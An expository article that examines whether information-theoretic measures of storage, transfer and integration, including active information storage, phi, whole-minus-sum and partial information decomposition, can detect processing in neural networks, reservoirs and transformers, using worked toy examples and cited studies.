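# Can measures of information storage and integration detect processing in trained neural networks?

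## What would count as processing, and what do the tests look for?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies them by connection strengths (the weights), adds them up and passes on a result, its activation. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input.

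Researchers can use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948, to describe what information a network's activations carry. Neuroscientists and students of complex systems have used it to measure how much information a system retains over time, and how much more its parts carry together than separately. A high score on either measure seems to indicate that the system computes. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, goes further and links one measure of integration to experience.

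A problem arises when a network performs its task but the measure is zero. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of four noisy on-off units. In the first, every unit reads the other three, so signals circulate. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. When the first unit is set and the output is read two steps later, both networks give the same answers with exactly the same probabilities. Yet φ, integrated information theory's measure of how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its parts, is 0.28 bits for the circulating network and 0 for the chain.

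The chain scores zero, yet it gives the same outputs as the other network for the same inputs. So either the chain does process something, or "processing" means something that input-output behavior doesn't settle. He and colleagues don't conclude from the zero that the chain processes nothing, but a reader easily could, especially if the network were a large language model, whose internals nobody can take in at a glance.

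### Four senses of the word

A network processes its input in the *functional* sense if its output depends on that input in a way that matters for the task. We can tell that a network does this, without looking inside it, if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data (a competent model, from here on). If the task is to pass on the input, the chain also qualifies, even though its φ is zero.

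The *informational* sense concerns what happens among the parts. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) matches memory, communication and processing to three measurable operations: information storage, transfer and modification. It uses "processing" only for modification, which can mislead readers new to that literature. Storage is information in a unit's past that reappears in its next state. Transfer is information in one unit's past that helps predict another unit's next state, beyond what the second unit's own past predicts. Modification combines information from several sources into something that no subset of them would have predicted. Memory tests such as active information storage, which is the mutual information between a unit's past and its next state, measure only storage. Measures of synergy, the information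 available only from several units jointly, come closest to measuring modification, although researchers often present them as measures of integration.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) describes a full profile of information storage, transfer and modification as a "footprint" of the algorithm. According to the paper, this footprint is useful for ruling out candidate algorithms but does not identify the algorithm.

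The *procedural* sense depends on whether the network uses a general procedure or looks the answer up. Wibral and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which a mechanical computer can win by brute force and a young child by flexible use of rules. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of lookup, a machine that passes for intelligent by consulting an enormous stored table of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat the sceptical view of language models as the claim that these models approximate Block's machine. Good performance on new inputs rules out a table that holds only the training examples, but not a larger table that also covers the new inputs.

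Interventions bear on the procedural sense more directly than recordings do. In an intervention, a researcher sets or replaces internal activations and observes the output. He et al. trained 30 small networks to report whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the sequences were six digits long and a 64-entry lookup table would do as well. They then replaced the activations of some hidden units with those from a run on a different sequence, and measured how few of the six units they had to swap before the output followed the other sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four, so the networks differed internally despite their identical accuracy. This kind of swap locates the running count but doesn't show how the network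 updates it.

φ addresses the *integrative* sense of processing, in which the parts form a causally integrated whole, so that cutting the system anywhere loses something. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) summarise φ as deriving from the information that a whole system's current state contains about its own states one step back and one step ahead, minus whatever the separate parts can account for. According to the theory, a patch of matter is a substrate of consciousness if its φ exceeds that of every patch overlapping with it.

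Under that theory, however, the chain's score of zero does not imply that nothing is being processed. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows that digital computers might emulate any function that conscious humans perform and still experience nothing, or nothing like what humans do. The theory deliberately separates function from integration. Integration can also occur in networks that haven't been trained to do anything: in 400 four-unit networks drawn at random, He and colleagues found some states with φ above zero. The meaning of a neural network's φ also depends on whether it is computed for the program or the hardware. The theory is about physical causes, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a program's abstract logic might be highly integrated while the hardware that runs it is not. Computing φ from a network diagram therefore assumes that the diagram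 represents the machine's physical causal structure.

So if a measure of processing in one sense is zero, concluding that processing in another sense is absent requires a further argument connecting the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists measuring one quantity and making a claim about another among the common errors in research on the insides of AI models.

### Networks that loop and networks that do not

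One of the two networks in the puzzle is feed-forward and the other is recurrent. Signals in a feed-forward network pass once from input to output. In a recurrent network, they can return to units that influenced them, so the network carries a state from one moment to the next. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state s_t is a function of the old state s_{t−1} and the new input x_t. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feed-forward network that computes the same function, by copying all its units once per step and wiring each copy to the next.

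Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The network works on each token's vector separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds to the current token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

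The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how, at each step, the model processes only the new token, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and computes attention over everything stored there.

Descriptions differ on whether this amounts to a memory. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats the cache as an internal state that summarises the past sequence, which makes a transformer look much like a recurrent system. Mozer and colleagues class the standard transformer as purely feed-forward, because the model never revises what the cache holds and activation flows only from shallow layers to deep ones. They illustrate the limitation with a story about a man who takes his fishing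 pole to "the bank". If the model identifies the riverside meaning only in the sixth block, the first five blocks cannot use that result when they process later words. Each update that builds on the previous one has to happen in a higher block, so the number of blocks limits how many such updates the model can make.

Both descriptions seem accurate, but they draw the boundary of the system in different places. A measurement that includes the cache in the system will detect a great deal of retained information, while one that follows a single layer's activations from token to token may detect much less. The researcher's choice of what to treat as one unit of the system (a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer) can determine the result before any data are collected.

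Beckmann and Queloz note that a model's possession of a concept shows in its activations, although the weights encode it. A measure of storage in activity captures only what persists while the network runs, so it may detect none of the effects that training on years of text had on the weights.

### Bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

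H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when one learns another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left in X once Y is known. Let the input to a unit be a fair coin flip. A unit that copies the flip shares 1 bit with it. A unit that copies it correctly nine times in ten shares about 0.53 bits, and a unit stuck at "on" shares none.

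Zero mutual information between an input and an output doesn't mean that the input has no effect. For example, suppose a unit computes exclusive-or, turning on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and the inputs are independent fair coin flips. Each input alone shares 0 bits with the output, because the output is on half the time whatever that input's value. Together, the two inputs share 1 bit with the output. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), can detect the effect of a single input because it measures what X and Y share once Z is known. If X and Z are the two inputs and Y is the output, it equals 1 bit, since X determines Y once Z is known.

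Mutual information also depends on both the network and the inputs it receives. Wibral and colleagues give the example of showing a person pictures in the far infrared, in which case the visual system would seem to encode almost nothing. Similarly, if a deterministic feed-forward network receives the same input repeatedly, its activations are constant and have zero entropy, so the mutual information between any two of its parts is zero, however capable the network is.

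Another of their examples separates information transfer from causation. While a record plays, sound carries information from the groove to the listener's inner ear, and measured transfer is positive. If the needle then hits a crack and keeps repeating the same passage, the neural response eventually becomes fully predictable from its own past. The sound adds nothing to the prediction, so measured transfer falls to zero. The sound still causes the ear to respond, but zero is the correct result because the measure tracks only how much the sound improves prediction.

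### When a reading is evidence

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines a test's sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition whom the test marks positive, and its specificity as the proportion of people without the condition whom it marks negative. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The chance that a particular result is right also depends on how common the condition is.

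The chance that a network has some kind of processing despite a null result depends on how common that processing is among the networks tested. Suppose a measure has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 500 of 1,000 networks have the processing, the measure misses 50 of them and correctly gives a null result for 400 of the other 500, so 11% of the networks with a null result have the processing. If 950 have it, the measure misses 95 and correctly gives a null result for 40 of the other 50, so 70% of the networks with a null result have it. A competent model is much more like a member of the second group, at least for processing in the functional sense, which competence all but guarantees.

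The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how often the measure gives a null when the property is present, divided by how often it does so when the property is absent. In the invented case, this ratio is 10% to 80%, or one in eight, which is reasonably good evidence against the property even when it doesn't outweigh the starting odds. If a measure returns zero for every feed-forward network, whether or not it can do its task, the ratio among feed-forward networks is exactly one, so a zero provides no evidence about their ability.

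False positives have had more attention. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found, using the then-standard analysis, that activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the test on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that result, but other false positives are harder to remove.

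Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a popular method that breaks activations down into features a person can describe and scores how well each description predicts where its feature is active. In their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. A simpler quantity did separate them, as features became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers only in the trained model.

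Wibral and colleagues warn that with small samples, putting observed frequencies straight into the formulas gives biased values. A researcher therefore usually has to compare any non-zero score with one from scrambled or control data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) runs that check with an encoder that carries no information about its target, and counts every score above zero as a false positive. With n samples, chance correlations are typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.1 for a hundred samples.

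The right negative control for processing is less obvious. A network with random weights is a good control for the functional sense, since it cannot do the task, but a poor one for the informational sense. Heap and colleagues say that a random network arguably still performs a basic computation, such as preserving or amplifying structure in its input. Its units certainly pass information along and combine it. A storage measure that gives trained and random networks the same score may be correctly detecting that both store information.

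Estimating sensitivity requires positive controls, which are networks that definitely have the property. These are plentiful for the functional sense, because any competent network qualifies, and researchers can count how many competent models a measure scores at zero. For the procedural sense, researchers must already know how the network gets its answers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists benchmarks with a known ground truth among the field's unsolved questions. For the integrative sense, researchers can compute φ exactly in networks of four or five units and check any substitute measure against it. But according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed φ for any real physical system, and experimenters instead report proxies with no known bound on how far they differ from it. Nobody knows how often such a proxy reads zero on a large system whose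 φ is high.

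## What do memory tests measure, and which memories do they miss?

Tests of memory are easier to check than tests of integration, because you can build a small unit with a known memory and work out by hand what a test returns for it. A unit with a single bit of state is enough to show that a standard measure of storage can both overestimate and underestimate memory.

### Predicting a unit from its own past

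Lizier and colleagues define the active information storage of a unit as

A = I(x(n−k+1), …, x(n) ; x(n+1)), as k grows without limit,

where x(n) is the unit's state at step n and k is the number of past states that count as its history. The measure gives the number of bits that the unit's own history supplies about its next state. A unit with two states can score at most 1 bit, because its next state has at most 1 bit of uncertainty to remove.

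Any remaining uncertainty must come from other units, the input or noise. Transfer entropy, the framework's measure of transfer, is the part of this uncertainty that another unit's past accounts for. Anything a unit's own past predicts therefore counts as storage, even if another unit caused it. If one neuron drives another in a steady rhythm, the driven neuron scores for storage and receives no measured transfer, like the listener's ear in the previous section once the record kept repeating. Wibral, Lizier and colleagues accept this result in *Local active information storage* (2014) because they aim to divide up the apparent sources of information, whatever the underlying causes.

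How to measure information modification is less settled. Lizier and colleagues first added the information a unit stores to the information transferred to it from each source, taken separately. They took a negative total at a given step as a sign that the sources were interacting. But the total counts some information twice, and they now call it a heuristic rather than a measure.

A unit that alternates between 0 and 1 and ignores its input gets the maximum score of 1 bit. Over a long run it is on half the time, so its next state has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing its last state removes all of it. The unit does have to carry its phase from one step to the next, and Lizier and colleagues explicitly count periodic sequences as storage. But the score doesn't show whether the unit has retained any of its input.

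The average can also hide a good deal. At a single step, the contribution to storage is

log₂ [ p(next state | history) / p(next state) ],

which is negative when the history made the actual next state less likely. Lizier and colleagues computed this for cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that each update from their own state and their neighbours' states. In one automaton, a cell in a repeating background pattern continued the pattern with probability 0.75, against 0.48 without the history, for a contribution of about 0.66 bits. When a moving pattern interrupted the background, the state that occurred had a probability of 0.25 given the history and 0.52 without it, and the contribution was about −1.1 bits.

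Those figures use histories of 16 steps. An on-off cell has 65,536 possible histories of that length, and the experiment had 10,000 cells over 600 steps, which gives roughly 90 observations per history. A unit with ten distinguishable levels would need far more data, since it has 10,000 possible histories over just four steps. Wibral and colleagues warn that using too few past states underestimates storage, and using too many for the available data overestimates it.

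### A perfect memory that scores zero

Now take a unit that keeps the running parity of a series of fair coin flips. At each step a flip u(n+1), either 0 or 1, arrives, and the unit updates its state by exclusive-or:

x(n+1) = x(n) XOR u(n+1).

A flip of 1 reverses the state and a flip of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the unit starts at 0, the flips 1, 0, 1, 1 take it through the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The state is 1 whenever the unit has received an odd number of 1s, however long the sequence.

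Suppose a researcher records only the states and tries to predict the next one. Whatever x(n) is, the next flip reverses it half the time. The researcher can work out the earlier flips from the recorded states, but the flips are independent, so this doesn't help predict the next one. The next state has 1 bit of entropy with or without the history, so active information storage is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for any length of history. Excess entropy, a broader measure that relates a unit's whole past to its whole future, is also 0 bits, because the recorded states are statistically identical to a series of independent coin flips.

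The memory appears once the current flip is known. If the flip is 1, the next state is the opposite of the last one, and if it is 0, the two are the same. So

I(x(n) ; x(n+1) | u(n+1)) = H(x(n+1) | u(n+1)) − H(x(n+1) | x(n), u(n+1)) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This is the exclusive-or effect from the previous section, with the unit's own past as one of the two inputs. All the information about the next state is synergy between the past and the flip, so a measure that uses only the past cannot detect it.

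Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, used this unit to argue for a corrected measure. Input-corrected storage is active information storage with the current input held fixed:

A_U = I(x(n−k+1), …, x(n) ; x(n+1) | u(n+1)).

They compared the parity unit with a forwarding unit, which copies its current input to its output and has no memory. They also used a second kind of input, a "sticky" sequence that repeats its last value with probability 0.7. Under sticky input, the forwarding unit's past predicts its next state, but only because the input itself is regular. With a history of one step, its uncorrected score is about 0.12 bits.

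For these inputs, longer histories would not bring the uncorrected scores to the intuitively right values of 0 for the forwarding unit and 1 for the parity unit, although Obst and colleagues write that they eventually would. The parity unit stays at 0 under coin flips, as shown above. The forwarding unit stays at 0.12 under sticky input, because only the last value of a sticky sequence helps to predict the next. The parity unit reaches the same 0.12 under sticky input, because two successive states reveal the last input, which helps to predict the next one.

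| Unit | Input | Active information storage (long history) | Input-corrected storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | coin flips | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Forwarding | sticky | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| Running parity | coin flips | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Running parity | sticky | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |
| Alternating | either (ignored) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Without the correction, the unit with a memory and the unit without one get identical scores under both inputs, and more data would not change this.

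The correction also has limits. The alternating unit still scores a full bit, because fixing an input makes no difference to a unit that ignores it. The formula also fixes only the current input. A unit that copies the *previous* input, received over a slow connection, still scores about 0.10 bits under sticky input, because the regularity of older inputs still affects its score. Older inputs could also be fixed, but fixing the whole sequence from the start would return the parity unit's score to zero, because its state follows from its starting state and the flips. Any deterministic network would score zero for the same reason. How much of the input to hold fixed is therefore a substantive choice, and it matters again for language models, whose input contains the entire conversation.

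### Reconstructing old inputs

Engineers who want to know what a network retains often skip prediction and try to recover the old inputs from its present state. Obst and Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the standard version, linear memory capacity. For each delay k, a researcher trains an output y_k, a weighted sum of the network's current activations and input, to reproduce the input v from k steps ago. The score for that delay is the squared correlation between the two,

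MC_k = cov²(v(t−k), y_k(t)) / [σ²(v(t)) σ²(y_k(t))],

which is 1 if the output tracks the old input perfectly and 0 if it doesn't track it at all. The memory capacity is the sum over all delays. With independent random inputs it cannot exceed the number of units.

A chain in which each unit copies the one before nearly reaches that limit, since each unit holds one old input. Such a chain is like the feed-forward network with φ of zero in the previous section, but without the noise. Yet if the inputs are coin flips, every unit has zero active information storage, because its own past states don't help predict what its neighbour will pass on next. A researcher who measures the chain one unit at a time therefore misses its memory of recent inputs. Lizier and colleagues define a collective version of excess entropy that uses the states of all units jointly, and this does detect such copying.

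The parity unit has the opposite problem. Its linear memory capacity is zero, because the parity of a long series of flips is uncorrelated with any single flip in it. Here the zero is accurate in its way, since the unit really has lost the individual flips and kept only a summary of them. A broader test that Obst and Boedecker also describe, information processing capacity, replaces the old inputs with a list of functions of them and scores how well a linear output can reproduce each:

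C = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (mean square of the target).

The unit gets a perfect score on the running parity if the test includes it as a target, but otherwise the test misses the only thing the unit remembers. A reconstruction test can therefore show that a network's state contains particular information, but a failure applies only to the targets and kind of readout tested.

### Reservoirs near the edge of chaos

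The best-known application of storage measures to neural networks is to reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed internal connections. Training adjusts only the weights from the reservoir to the output, so any storage inside the reservoir comes from its random wiring and its input rather than from learning the task.

Small disturbances die out in some reservoirs and grow in others, and the boundary between the two is called the edge of chaos. The Lyapunov exponent locates this boundary. Researchers estimate it by running two slightly different copies of a network and measuring how fast the difference between them shrinks (a negative exponent) or grows (a positive one).

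Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, measured storage and transfer across this boundary in reservoirs of 150 units. They drew the internal weights from a normal distribution, varied its width, and built 50 reservoirs at each setting. They computed active information storage with a history of two steps from 15,000 time points and averaged it over all units. Storage was barely measurable while the exponent was below −0.2, rose sharply near zero, and fell sharply again between zero and about 0.05. Transfer followed nearly the same curve.

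They also trained outputs for two tasks. The first was memory capacity, with one output for each of 300 delays. Capacity peaked very close to the boundary, at values above 30, well short of the limit of 150. The second task was to imitate NARMA-30, a system whose next output depends on its own last 30 outputs and on the product of the current input and the input 29 steps earlier. Always guessing the average gives an error of 1 on their scale. The error was around 0.8 for exponents between −0.9 and −0.4 and reached its minimum, 0.41, at −0.081. At −0.011, close to the peak in storage, it went as high as 142.

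The reservoirs that stored the most information were the best at one task and very poor at the other. Boedecker and colleagues suggest that near the boundary the reservoir retains inputs for too long, and those older than 30 steps interfere with the inputs needed for the task. They say that storage and performance have no one-to-one relation, and that much of the storage they measured seems unrelated to the task.

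They also describe performance in the stable range as still quite good, although measured storage there is low. That is generous for NARMA-30, where the error is 0.8. The low storage may also have a simpler cause in the estimator, which treats two activations as alike if they are within 0.2 of each other. Boedecker (2011) chose this setting in *Echo State Network Reservoir Shaping and Information Dynamics* to separate up to ten levels between −1 and 1. But the input weights were no larger than 0.1, so an input between −1 and 1 moved a unit by at most 0.1 directly, and in weakly connected reservoirs the other units add little. Unless the researchers rescaled the recordings first, nearly all the activations in those reservoirs would have counted as alike, and measured storage would have been near zero whatever the units retained. The trained output can still use such small signals by multiplying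 them by large weights.

Later studies have mostly weakened the idea that networks compute best at the edge of chaos. In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019) used a chip with 32 physical neurons that exchange brief pulses. The connections adjusted by a local rule that did not depend on any task, and the strength of the external input determined how close the network came to a critical point, where each pulse triggers one more on average. They then trained a linear classifier on 16 of the neurons to compute the sum of the last n input bits. The information measures were all highest near the critical point. The classifier summed 25 bits best near that point but summed 5 bits better well away from it, presumably because near the critical point the network still stored inputs that the task did not require.

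Even pure memory does not always peak at the boundary. *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos* (2019) derives three measures of short-term memory for random recurrent networks, including memory capacity and mutual information. All three peak somewhat before the boundary, where the network is stable while it receives input but would be unstable without it. *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (2020) gives two examples in which computational capacity falls as a reservoir approaches instability. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, conclude from this work that maximising a reservoir's entropy, which does peak near the boundary, is not enough to make it predict well. For recurrent networks with more structured wiring, *Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion* finds that reliable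 memory requires both being near the critical point and having inputs and outputs that align with the directions in which the network's activity is stable.

The reservoir results show that active information storage responds to a real change in how a network behaves, and that in random networks it tends to be high where memory lasts longest. But low storage doesn't imply that a network is bad at its task, or even that it remembers little. A later section discusses whether storage changes as training changes the internal weights.

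### Memories outside the activity

All of these tests work from activations. Following older work in neuroscience, Wibral and colleagues distinguish active storage, in which ongoing activity preserves the information, from passive storage in physical properties such as the strength of synapses (the connections between neurons). They defend measuring only activity by arguing that a system has to re-express stored information in its activity before it can use it.

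Information stored in a network's weights may not register as storage when the network expresses it in its output. Suppose a trained network can name the capital of any country, and a researcher asks about countries in random order. Each answer uses information the network has retained since training. But because the order is random, one answer doesn't help predict the next, so active information storage in the output is zero. The weights don't add to the score directly either, because they stay constant during the recording and a constant has no entropy. Measuring what the weights retain would require comparing many networks trained on different data.

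Some connections change while a network runs. In the brain, a synapse that has just been active can stay stronger or weaker for about a second. This can hold an item in working memory while the neurons are quiet, which researchers call activity-silent memory. In a toy example, two input lines, A and B, lead to one neuron, and a signal on either line temporarily strengthens that line's synapse. Once activity stops, every activation is zero whichever line was used, so no measure computed from activity during the pause can recover which line it was. A perturbation reveals it, because the same weak pulse sent down line A produces a stronger response if A was used earlier than if B was.

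In principle, a network with such connections could keep an item over a short delay with little or no sustained activity, so a storage score near zero during the delay would be weak evidence against memory. Wibral and colleagues argue that the network would have to re-express the item in activity to use it, so a complete lack of activity would be better evidence that the network wasn't working on the item.

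### The transformer's cache

A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it has no literal short-term synapses, but its key-value cache serves a similar function. Suppose a user mentions a name, writes 500 tokens about something else, and then asks for the name. The activations for the intervening tokens need not encode the name, because its keys and values stay in the cache, where an attention head can retrieve them when the question arrives.

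Cached keys and values are computed from earlier activations, so active information storage with an unlimited history would in principle cover them. In practice, this storage would be very hard to detect. A history of two tokens, like the two steps in the reservoir experiments, doesn't reach back as far as the name. A history of 500 tokens, each with thousands of numbers per layer, is too large for any estimator that counts how often each history occurs. Even with a perfect estimate, if recalling the name supplies 10 bits at one token in 500, the average is only 0.02 bits per token. The step-by-step version of the measure would suit this case better, because the contribution is concentrated at the moment of recall.

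Memory tests are just as likely to detect storage that isn't there. Neighbouring words in a text are related, so activations at one token will partly predict those at the next, even in a model that processes every token in isolation. Such a model is equivalent to the forwarding unit described earlier, with English text as the sticky input. A positive storage score from a language model therefore needs to be compared with the score of a control that receives the same text but has no access to earlier tokens.

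Input correction is awkward here because the model's output becomes its input. If the model writes "running total: 17" and later reads it back, the total is stored in the text, so a researcher who holds the text fixed removes it from the measurement. Holding all the text fixed removes everything, since the whole cache can be recomputed from the weights and the text so far, even though the cache can still be useful as a memory. A more direct test is to replace the cached entries for the name with entries from a conversation about someone else and check whether the answer changes.

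The cache could also contain more than a record of what the model has read. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts the computations at earlier ones, so a model might learn to compute things at one token that are only useful later. A researcher could look for this by training a second model with these adjustments blocked, so that it learns at each token only to predict the next. If the ordinarily trained model did better at late tokens, a likely reason would be that it had computed useful information for them in advance. If the two did equally well, the first might still be storing information useful for later tokens, because what helps predict the next token may also help with later ones.

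When a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations at the line break might already represent a word for the end of that line. Finding that word in recorded activations would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher could intervene by replacing the represented word with another. If the model then composed a line leading to the new ending, it would have to be using the information.

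### Asking a model to hold a number

Behavioural tests try to detect memory from answers alone. A person can silently think of a number between 1 and 10 and answer questions about it a minute later. To test a language model for the same ability, a researcher could ask it to choose a number in that range without revealing it, and then ask, in separate continuations of the conversation, whether the number is 1, 2, and so on up to 10. If the model settles on one number each time and answers truthfully, its rates of answering yes to the ten questions should add up to 1.

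A model can pass the test without any memory, because if it answers yes to each question one time in ten, its rates add up to exactly 1. Repeating the questions from an identical transcript makes the test much stricter. In a standard transformer, chance enters only when the software picks the next token, and every token it picks becomes part of the text. After the model has replied "I've chosen one", its cache depends only on the weights and the text, so it has nowhere to store a number that varies between identical transcripts. If it is holding a 7, it should answer yes to 7 in nearly every continuation of that text and to the other numbers in almost none.

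So a transformer cannot make a random choice and keep it entirely private, as the person does. It could still compute a definite number from the conversation, store it in the cache and answer consistently. If the model fails the test, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it didn't do this or did it but didn't use the stored number when answering. The test also doesn't measure the model's memory for things it has been told, which the same cache holds and which the model may recall perfectly.

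When a model writes out hidden reasoning before it replies, the same weights can pass or fail a memory test depending on whether the surrounding software keeps that reasoning between turns. The model can write "my number is 7" in its reasoning, and if the software keeps that text for the next turn, the model only has to read it back. If the software deletes the text, the number is lost unless the visible reply depends on which number it was.

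## How is integration measured?

Measures of integration compare a whole system with its parts, so they can detect memory that doesn't show in any single unit, such as the copying chain's. The measures differ in what they compare and where they divide the system.

### Whole minus sum

The simplest measure takes the information that the whole system's earlier state gives about its present state. It then subtracts the information that each part's earlier state gives about that same part:

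whole-minus-sum = I(X(t−τ) ; X(t)) − Σ I(M_k(t−τ) ; M_k(t)),

where X is the whole system, M_k is its k-th part and τ is the time lag. The formula descends from a 2008 version of integrated information theory. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, interpret the result as the predictive power that one loses by splitting the system up.

In the *swapping pair*, two on-off units, A and B, take each other's last state at every step. The lag is one step, and two independent coin flips set the starting state of each of many short runs. The pair's earlier state fully determines its present one, so it gives 2 bits of information about it. A's own past gives no information about A's present, which came from B, and the same is true of B. The score is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

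In the *separate pair*, each unit copies itself. The pair still retains 2 bits, but A's past now accounts for one and B's past for the other, so the score is 2 − 2 = 0.

In the *identical pair*, each unit again copies itself, but a single coin flip sets both, so they always agree. The pair has only two possible states and retains 1 bit. Each unit alone also retains 1 bit, but it is the same bit. The formula subtracts it twice, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

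The swapping pair and the separate pair each store 2 bits, and neither does a task. Their scores differ only because the swapping pair moves information between its units and the separate pair doesn't. The swapping pair's score also depends on the lag. It drops from 2 bits to 0 at a lag of two, because after two steps each unit has its own old state back.

A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggest treating the score as a balance, in which synergy raises the score and redundancy lowers it. A positive score then shows that the whole predicts better than its parts, but a score of zero or less doesn't rule this out. For example, suppose two parts each hold two units. At every step, one bit moves from the second part to the first, and a fresh coin flip replaces it. Both parts also keep a copy of another bit, which never changes. The whole system retains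 2 bits and each part alone retains 1, so the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though information moves between the parts.

A system with more than two units can be split in several ways, so researchers must also choose where to split it. They usually look for the split across which the parts are least integrated. But two parts can share no more information than the smaller one holds, so searching for the lowest score tends to split off a single unit. To offset this, researchers often divide each score by the entropy of the smaller part when comparing splits, then report the original score for the split they chose.

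### Total correlation

An older idea leaves time out altogether. Total correlation is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

total correlation = Σ H(M_k) − H(X).

Total correlation is 0 bits for the swapping and separate pairs, because the two units in each pair are independent at any one moment. The identical pair has the highest total correlation, 1 bit, and the lowest whole-minus-sum score.

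Units can have a high total correlation without influencing each other. If eight units copy the same coin flip, their entropies add up to 8 bits while the group has an entropy of 1 bit, which gives a total correlation of 7 bits. The units in one layer of a neural network receive input from the same source, so a high total correlation among them may only reflect that shared input.

Another measure, stochastic interaction, adds total correlation to the whole-minus-sum score and is never negative. It equals 2 bits for the swapping pair and 0 for the other two.

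### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to separate the things that whole-minus-sum mixes together. It takes two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, and divides the information that the sources carry about the target into four amounts: redundant, unique to X₁, unique to X₂, and synergistic. These have to satisfy

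I(X₁ ; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁,

I(X₂ ; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂,

I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

In exclusive-or, neither input alone shares any information with the output. If no amount can be negative, the redundant and unique amounts must be zero, so the whole bit that the two inputs together share with the output is synergy.

In most cases, the equations don't have a single solution. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that there are three equations and four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one of the amounts separately, usually redundancy. For example, an AND gate turns on only when both inputs are on. If its inputs are two fair coin flips, each input alone shares 0.31 bits with the output, and both together share 0.81 bits. If redundancy is zero, each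 input has 0.31 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.19 bits. If redundancy is 0.31 bits, neither input has unique information and synergy is 0.50 bits. Any redundancy from zero to 0.31 bits satisfies the equations.

A common definition of redundancy is the smaller of I(X₁ ; Y) and I(X₂ ; Y), which gives the second answer for the AND gate. Riedl and Rosas say this definition is standard for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables but may be unsuitable for others. They add that some properties researchers want from a redundancy function are incompatible, so no single function is best for every purpose.

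The separate pair shows how the minimum rule can find synergy between units that never interact. The sources are now A and B, and the target is the pair's next state. Each unit alone gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2. The rule therefore finds 1 bit of redundancy, although the units hold independent coin flips, and the equations then force 1 bit of synergy. One of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas describe uses this same quantity, the synergy of two units about their joint future. Researchers have also used the minimum rule to study synergy in language models. A positive score under this rule therefore needs a control in which the units don't interact.

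The target can be something other than the system's own future. Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task. This ties the measure much more closely to function than whole-minus-sum, which doesn't refer to a task, but the result then depends on which outcome the researcher picks.

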